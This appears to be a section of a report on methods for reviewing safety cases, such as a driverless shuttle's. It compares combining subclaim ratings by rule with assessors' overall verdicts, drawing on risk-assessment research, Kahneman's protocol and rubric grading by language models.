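Planted flaws are the most practical basis for directly comparing rules with assessors' impressions, because researchers can run a trial within a year and know which arguments are flawed. The following design would test three rules this way.

The researchers write 24 short safety arguments based on public ones, each with about ten subclaims and the supporting evidence. Every argument has a sound version and a broken version. A third of the broken versions have one fatal flaw in an otherwise strong argument, a third have several moderate weaknesses that add up, and a third have subclaims with a hidden dependence on the same bad test. This mixture prevents the choice of flaws from favouring one rule. Engineers outside the project check that the flaws are realistic and that the sound versions have no serious flaws.

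**Groups.** The researchers randomly assign 72 practising assessors to three groups of 24:

| Group | What each assessor provides |
|---|---|
| Impression | An overall verdict and a confidence rating |
| Ratings | A rating for each subclaim, and no verdict |
| Both | A rating for each subclaim, then an overall verdict |

Each assessor reads six sound and six broken arguments, and never both versions of the same one. Nobody tells them how many arguments are broken or how many flaws to expect. All assessors list the flaws they notice. A few weeks later, each assessor judges disguised copies of two of the arguments. Recruiting assessors would be the hardest part. Graydon and Holloway suggest that employers could let staff donate time to such studies, as they already do for reviewing technical papers.

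The three rules score an argument by the average of its subclaim scores, their product, or the lowest one. Any rule catches more broken arguments with a stricter threshold, so the researchers use a pilot study to set each rule's threshold so that it rejects the same share of sound arguments as unaided assessors do. They publish the rules and thresholds before the trial starts. The main result is the share of broken arguments that each method rejects. Independent judges, who don't know which group a comment came from, decide whether it identifies a planted flaw. The researchers mix in sham flaws to measure the judges' errors.

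Detecting a difference between 40% and 60% requires about 94 verdicts on broken arguments in each group, by the formula used earlier for failure rates. Verdicts from the same assessor tend to be similar, and a correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the requirement to about 141, which is still below the 144 that each group provides.

Different results would support different changes in practice:

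| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In the group that does both, a rule catches more broken arguments than the assessors' own verdicts | Assessors rate subclaims well enough but combine the ratings badly |
| In that group, rules and verdicts do equally well, and both beat the impression group | Rating every subclaim improves the review, and the formula adds nothing |
| In that group, the verdicts beat every rule | Assessors use something that the ratings leave out, or the rules combine the ratings badly |
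| The weakest-subclaim rule wins on fatal flaws and loses on accumulated weaknesses | No single rule suits every kind of argument |
| All the methods miss the same flaws, and few assessors list them | Assessors fail to notice the flaws, which no way of combining ratings can correct |

The trial could easily miss a difference of ten points between groups, so a finding of no significant difference would not mean that the methods were equally good. To claim that, the researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, as *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* did with 15 points of recall. With groups of this size and detection rates near 50%, the observed rates would have to be within about three points of each other to rule out a 15-point difference. The comparison within the group that does both is likely to be more sensitive, because the rule and the verdict come from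 the same person's reading of the same file.

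## Procedures that use both judgment and rules

The third group in that trial would rate every subclaim and then give an overall verdict. Psychologists who assess violent offenders already work roughly this way, and so do a few companies. Their procedures combine fixed steps with judgment, which people may use to rate the parts of a case, combine the ratings, or override a rule, depending on the procedure.

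| Procedure | Rating the parts | Combining the ratings | Overriding the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | No separate ratings | A person | Does not arise |
| Mechanical rule | A person, or records | A formula | Not allowed |
| Rule with overrides | A person, or records | A formula | A person, for stated reasons |
| Structured professional judgment | A person, using a fixed list | The same person | Does not arise |
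| Mediating assessments protocol | Several people, separately | A group that has seen all the ratings | Does not arise |

### Structured professional judgment

In structured professional judgment, an evaluator rates a person on a fixed list of risk factors and then uses their own judgment to decide how dangerous that person is. *Psychometric properties of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment* (Allard, Higgs and Slight, 2024) identifies the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA) of 1995 as the first tool of this kind. The evaluator marks each of its 20 items, such as recent employment problems and past violations of "no contact" orders, as absent, partially or possibly present, or present, and then considers them all to rate the risk as low, moderate or high. With an actuarial tool, the evaluator would instead add up the item scores and look up the total in a table. SARA has no such table,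 so two evaluators who agree on every item can still give different risk ratings.

Meehl's successors would expect the free verdict to make predictions worse. Chevalier (2017), in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings*, tested this by comparing evaluators' verdicts with a plain sum of their item ratings in 69 samples with 10,871 people. She measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that someone who went on to be violent had received a higher rating than someone who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The verdicts averaged 0.701 and the sums 0.698. The two differed significantly in only eight of the 69 samples.

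The verdicts also contained information that the sums lacked. When Chevalier put both into one statistical model, a higher verdict was associated with higher odds of violence among people with the same sum (odds ratio 1.96). She had worried that researchers might publish this kind of analysis only when it favoured the verdicts, so she asked them for additional results.

These findings are compatible because two equally accurate but imperfect measures can each catch something that the other misses. If two measures each correlate r with the outcome and s with each other, their average (on a common scale) correlates with the outcome at

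r × √(2 / (1 + s))

With invented values of 0.35 for r and 0.70 for s, the average is 0.38. The gain is small, but it requires no extra work from an evaluator who has already given both the ratings and a verdict. Chevalier's results therefore suggest using the verdict as one more cue, and give less support to letting it replace the sum.

Meta-analyses that compare these tools with actuarial ones have mostly found little difference. Palo Alto University summarises two of the largest. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) covered nine tools in 68 studies with 25,980 people, and found that the two types predicted violence about equally well. A 2012 follow-up with 24,827 people again found no significant difference between the types. Neither type was very accurate. When tools for violent offending were used, 41% of the people classed as high risk went on to offend violently, and 91% of those classed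 as low risk did not. The preregistered meta-analysis of 2025 compared tools with unstructured judgment, so it does not show which type of tool is better.

Supporters of structured professional judgment argue that evaluators should keep their discretion because it doesn't reduce accuracy, and because their account of why someone might become violent also helps in choosing treatment and supervision. Supporters of actuarial tools can reply that discretion doesn't improve accuracy either. *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth in acute institutions* (2026) accepts that the two approaches predict about equally well, but warns that discretion may introduce bias and make ratings more variable.

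The two camps describe the same evidence differently. According to Chevalier, a 2009 meta-analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon on sexual reoffending found a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.67 for actuarial tools, 0.66 for the summed items of a structured tool called the SVR-20, and only 0.46 for evaluators' verdicts. Palo Alto University's overview of the SVR-20 cites the same meta-analysis as showing that structured judgments based on that tool were among the most accurate. The most likely explanation is that the two accounts draw on different subsets of the studies. They also disagree about Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies. Palo Alto University credits it with showing that verdicts reached with structured tools are as accurate as actuarial tools, while Chevalier objects that Guy averaged the verdicts with the summed item scores within each sample, which hides any difference between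 them.

Much of the research on structured professional judgment has tested an unofficial rule that adds up item scores with equal weight, instead of the evaluator's overall judgment. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, a review of research on a widely used violence tool, found that 92% of 191 studies of the tool's second version relied on summed item scores. Allard and colleagues found that only eight of the studies of SARA specified that they had used the evaluator's overall judgment.

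The older evidence against unstructured judgment has weaknesses too. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews that favoured structure and found that two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions in place of professionals' judgments. The 2025 meta-analysis was meant to fill this gap with direct comparisons. Authorship is also a concern. Palo Alto University reports that studies by a tool's own designers found about twice the predictive validity that independent studies did, and that none of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed the conflict of interest.

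The first two versions of SARA let evaluators mark any item as "critical", meaning that it signalled imminent danger in that case. This is similar to letting an assessor decide that one weak subclaim is enough to reject a safety case. Allard and colleagues report that the third version dropped critical items because evaluators rarely used them and did not agree on which items were critical. A regulator who wants one bad rating to be decisive should probably define "bad" in advance instead of leaving it to each assessor.

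### The mediating assessments protocol

Daniel Kahneman had tried something similar in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted performance poorly, so he had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, report that a simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall ratings had. An intuitive prediction that the interviewer made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. Chevalier found the same pattern 60 years later.

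Kahneman and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for large business decisions, which they call the mediating assessments protocol. For a proposed takeover, it works as follows:

1. Before studying the target company, the team lists a handful of key questions, such as how good its managers are and what hidden liabilities it may have.
2. The team answers each question in its own chapter, using only the evidence for that question, and ends the chapter with a rating of how strongly this evidence favours the deal.
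3. The board goes through the chapters in order. Members consider each rating individually, then discuss it and accept or change it. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole.
4. Once all the ratings are on display, the board discusses the deal and votes.

As the *NZ Herald* reported, Kahneman told *The Washington Post* that one purpose of the protocol is "basically to delay intuition". People form a first impression quickly and then interpret later facts to fit it. An impressive product demonstration, for example, can raise an investor's opinion of the company's managers. Separate ratings limit this halo effect, and delaying the verdict lets it draw on all the ratings.

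The protocol has no formula. Kahneman and colleagues advise against explicit weights, partly because executives reject procedures that leave no room for intuition and partly because the criteria may interact. They also advise asking "make-or-break" questions first, such as whether a new technology works at all. This is close to a pass-or-fail rule, and it suits the shuttle well, since nobody needs to weigh the other evidence if the brakes don't work.

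Researchers have tested the parts of this protocol much more than the whole. Kahneman and colleagues cite dozens of studies in which structured job interviews led to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones. They also describe a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol. The firm's members believed that the protocol saved time and had led to better choices in several cases, but Kahneman and colleagues expected that measuring its effect would take years. A safety regulator would also have to wait years to measure the effect.

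### Averaging independent assessors

Both the army scores and the protocol depend on keeping judgments apart, and the benefit of doing so can be calculated. If n assessors make errors with the same standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two assessors correlate at ρ, the standard deviation of the error in their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Suppose three assessors of the shuttle each have a typical error of 0.15 in a rating. If their errors correlate at 0.3, averaging their ratings reduces the typical error to 0.11. If they talk before rating and the correlation rises to 0.8, averaging reduces the error only to 0.14. Adding more assessors would not remove an error they all share, such as failing to consider wet leaves.

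In the embankment experiment, the true height lay between the engineers' two clusters of predictions, so an average across both would probably have been more accurate than either cluster alone. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which some people saw others' estimates on factual questions before revising their own. The estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. Opening a review meeting with the senior assessor's opinion could easily have the same effect.

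Discussion is still useful because one assessor may have noticed a fact that the others missed. Assessors can keep their first ratings independent and still benefit from discussion by writing down their ratings before they meet, explaining the differences at the meeting, and then rating again. The first ratings also show how much they disagreed. Kahneman and colleagues report that when several professionals in an organisation judge the same case, their evaluations often differ by 50% or more, which usually surprises the organisation.

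### Overrides and distrust of algorithms

More recent studies support the 1989 conclusion of Dawes, Faust and Meehl that people override rules too often. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's meta-analysis included three studies in which evaluators could adjust an actuarial score for sexual reoffending, and in all three the adjusted scores predicted less accurately than the unadjusted ones. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that used a test to recommend applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the recommendations hired workers who left sooner. If these managers were using private knowledge to pick better workers, one would expect their workers to stay longer, although the managers may have cared about something other than how long workers stayed.

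Forbidding overrides may make people abandon the rule altogether. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Most of the experiments involved predicting how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than the model's.

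*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a partial remedy. Participants who could slightly adjust the model's forecasts chose to use the model much more often than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. A small amount of discretion may therefore be worth the loss in accuracy if it keeps people using a rule that predicts better than they do.

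*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Safety assessors resemble the professionals. Most of the practitioners who disliked quantitative methods in Diemert's interviews had never used one on a real system, so their dislike can't have come from watching one make errors. The reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues describe would come after the first accident involving a system approved using a formula. The regulator would then be under pressure to drop the formula, even if assessors had been approving more bad systems without it.

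### Itemised ratings by language models

Developers now often use language models to grade written work, and they must also choose between one overall grade and a list of separate ones. The results so far are mixed. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi et al., 2025) tested grading models with checklists made in six different ways. Using a checklist for selected questions tended to bring the models closer to human judgments when they picked the better of two answers. The benefit was less consistent when they scored a single answer, which is closer to what a safety assessor does.

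*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, treats rating individual criteria and combining the ratings as separate steps. The researchers trained language models to answer questions, mainly in medicine and science, using grades from another model. Grading against a list of criteria worked better than giving an overall grade without a list. Letting the grader read the whole list and then give a single score also worked better than taking a weighted sum of the separate criteria. The single-score method resembles structured professional judgment, which also uses a list of criteria without a formula for combining them.

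Neither experiment involved safety arguments, and both used standards of quality that ultimately came from people's opinions. The experiments give a regulator some reason to make a language model work through a list of subclaims, but little reason to think that adding up its ratings would work better than asking it for a verdict at the end.

### A combined procedure for the shuttle

A regulator of driverless shuttles could assemble a procedure from these pieces. Nobody has tested it, or any of its steps, against assessors' overall verdicts on safety cases. The evidence for each step comes mostly from elsewhere:

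| Step | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Search for defeaters | Practitioners' experience with safety cases |
| Rate each subclaim before giving a verdict | Army recruits, job interviews |
| Rate independently, then average | Factual estimates, the embankment predictions |
| Stop the case if a rating is below a floor | The logic of the argument; similar practice in reviews of clinical trials |
| Rank the remaining cases by a simple score | Students, patients and managers |
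| Limit overrides and count them | Hiring, risk of reoffending |

Before any case arrives, the regulator publishes the three subclaims that every shuttle's argument must contain and a minimum rating of 0.80 for each. Three assessors then read the file separately. Each one writes down any defeaters and rates the subclaims, or answers "don't know" if the file doesn't contain enough information.

For each item of evidence, they could also ask, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the shuttle would pass its dry-road tests with probability 0.98 if it braked safely in the rain, and 0.90 if it did not. The ratio is only 1.09, so passing the tests is very weak evidence that it brakes safely in the rain, however many tests there were.

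**Screening.** The assessors' invented ratings are as follows:

| Subclaim | First | Second | Third | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each listed hazard is mitigated | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The tests represent real roads | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The median for the tests is below 0.80, so the case goes back to the developer, even though the average of the three medians is 0.82.

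The regulator must also decide whether one low rating is enough to stop a case. Suppose each assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly rating a sound subclaim below the floor and a 60% chance of correctly rating a broken one below it, with independent errors. If any single low rating stops a case, the three assessors will catch a broken subclaim 94% of the time, but they will also stop 37% of the cases in which all three subclaims are sound. If a case stops only when a subclaim's median rating is below the floor, they will stop only 2% of the sound cases but catch a broken subclaim only 65% of the time. A sensible compromise is to stop the case when two assessors give low ratings, and to require a written answer from the developer when only one does.

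**Ranking.** Suppose the developer adds tests on wet roads and the median for that subclaim rises to 0.85. Every subclaim is now above the floor, and the average is 0.90. The assessors meet, discuss their differences and give overall ratings, with a median of 0.80. Averaging this with the 0.90 gives a score of 0.85. The score includes the overall rating because overall impressions added information in both the army interviews and Chevalier's samples. The regulator uses the score, which is not the probability that a shuttle is safe, only to rank shuttles that have passed the floor, for example to decide which ones need the closest monitoring in their first year.

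**Comparison with Assurance 2.0.** Bloomfield and Rushby order the steps differently. Assessors check the logic, then resolve any defeaters, and only then estimate confidence. This resembles Kahneman's advice to settle make-or-break questions first. But by the time assessors rate the subclaims, they may have spent weeks discussing the case and formed a shared opinion of it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer consensus ratings, whereas the evidence on averaging favours ratings that people write down before they talk.

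The shuttle's regulator could follow most of Bloomfield and Rushby's order and still keep the ratings independent. Before the first meeting, each assessor would work alone, checking the logic, then listing defeaters, then rating the subclaims. If the ratings revealed a problem, the assessors would return to the logic, which Bloomfield and Rushby also allow. The regulator could also vary the floor with the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on sound logic for every system but accept weaker evidence when less is at stake, so a shuttle that runs at walking pace might have a lower floor than one that shares a road with lorries.

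**Departures.** An assessor may stop a shuttle that has passed the floor, but only if they write down a specific reason that others can check, such as a change to the braking software after the tests. Nobody may approve a shuttle below the floor without new evidence. The *Challenger* disaster shows why assessors should not dismiss a specific doubt because the figures are good. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

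Each departure from the rule should lead to an investigation, so the regulator can find out fairly soon whether the doubt was justified. Suppose assessors stop 20 shuttles in this way over several years, and investigators find a serious fault in six of them. To interpret that result, the regulator needs to know how common serious faults are among the shuttles that nobody stopped, so it should investigate 20 of those, chosen at random. If only one has a serious fault, the assessors are probably noticing something that the ratings miss, and the regulator should add it to the list of subclaims. If six do, the assessors' doubts are no better than random selection at finding dangerous shuttles, and the floor is letting too many through.
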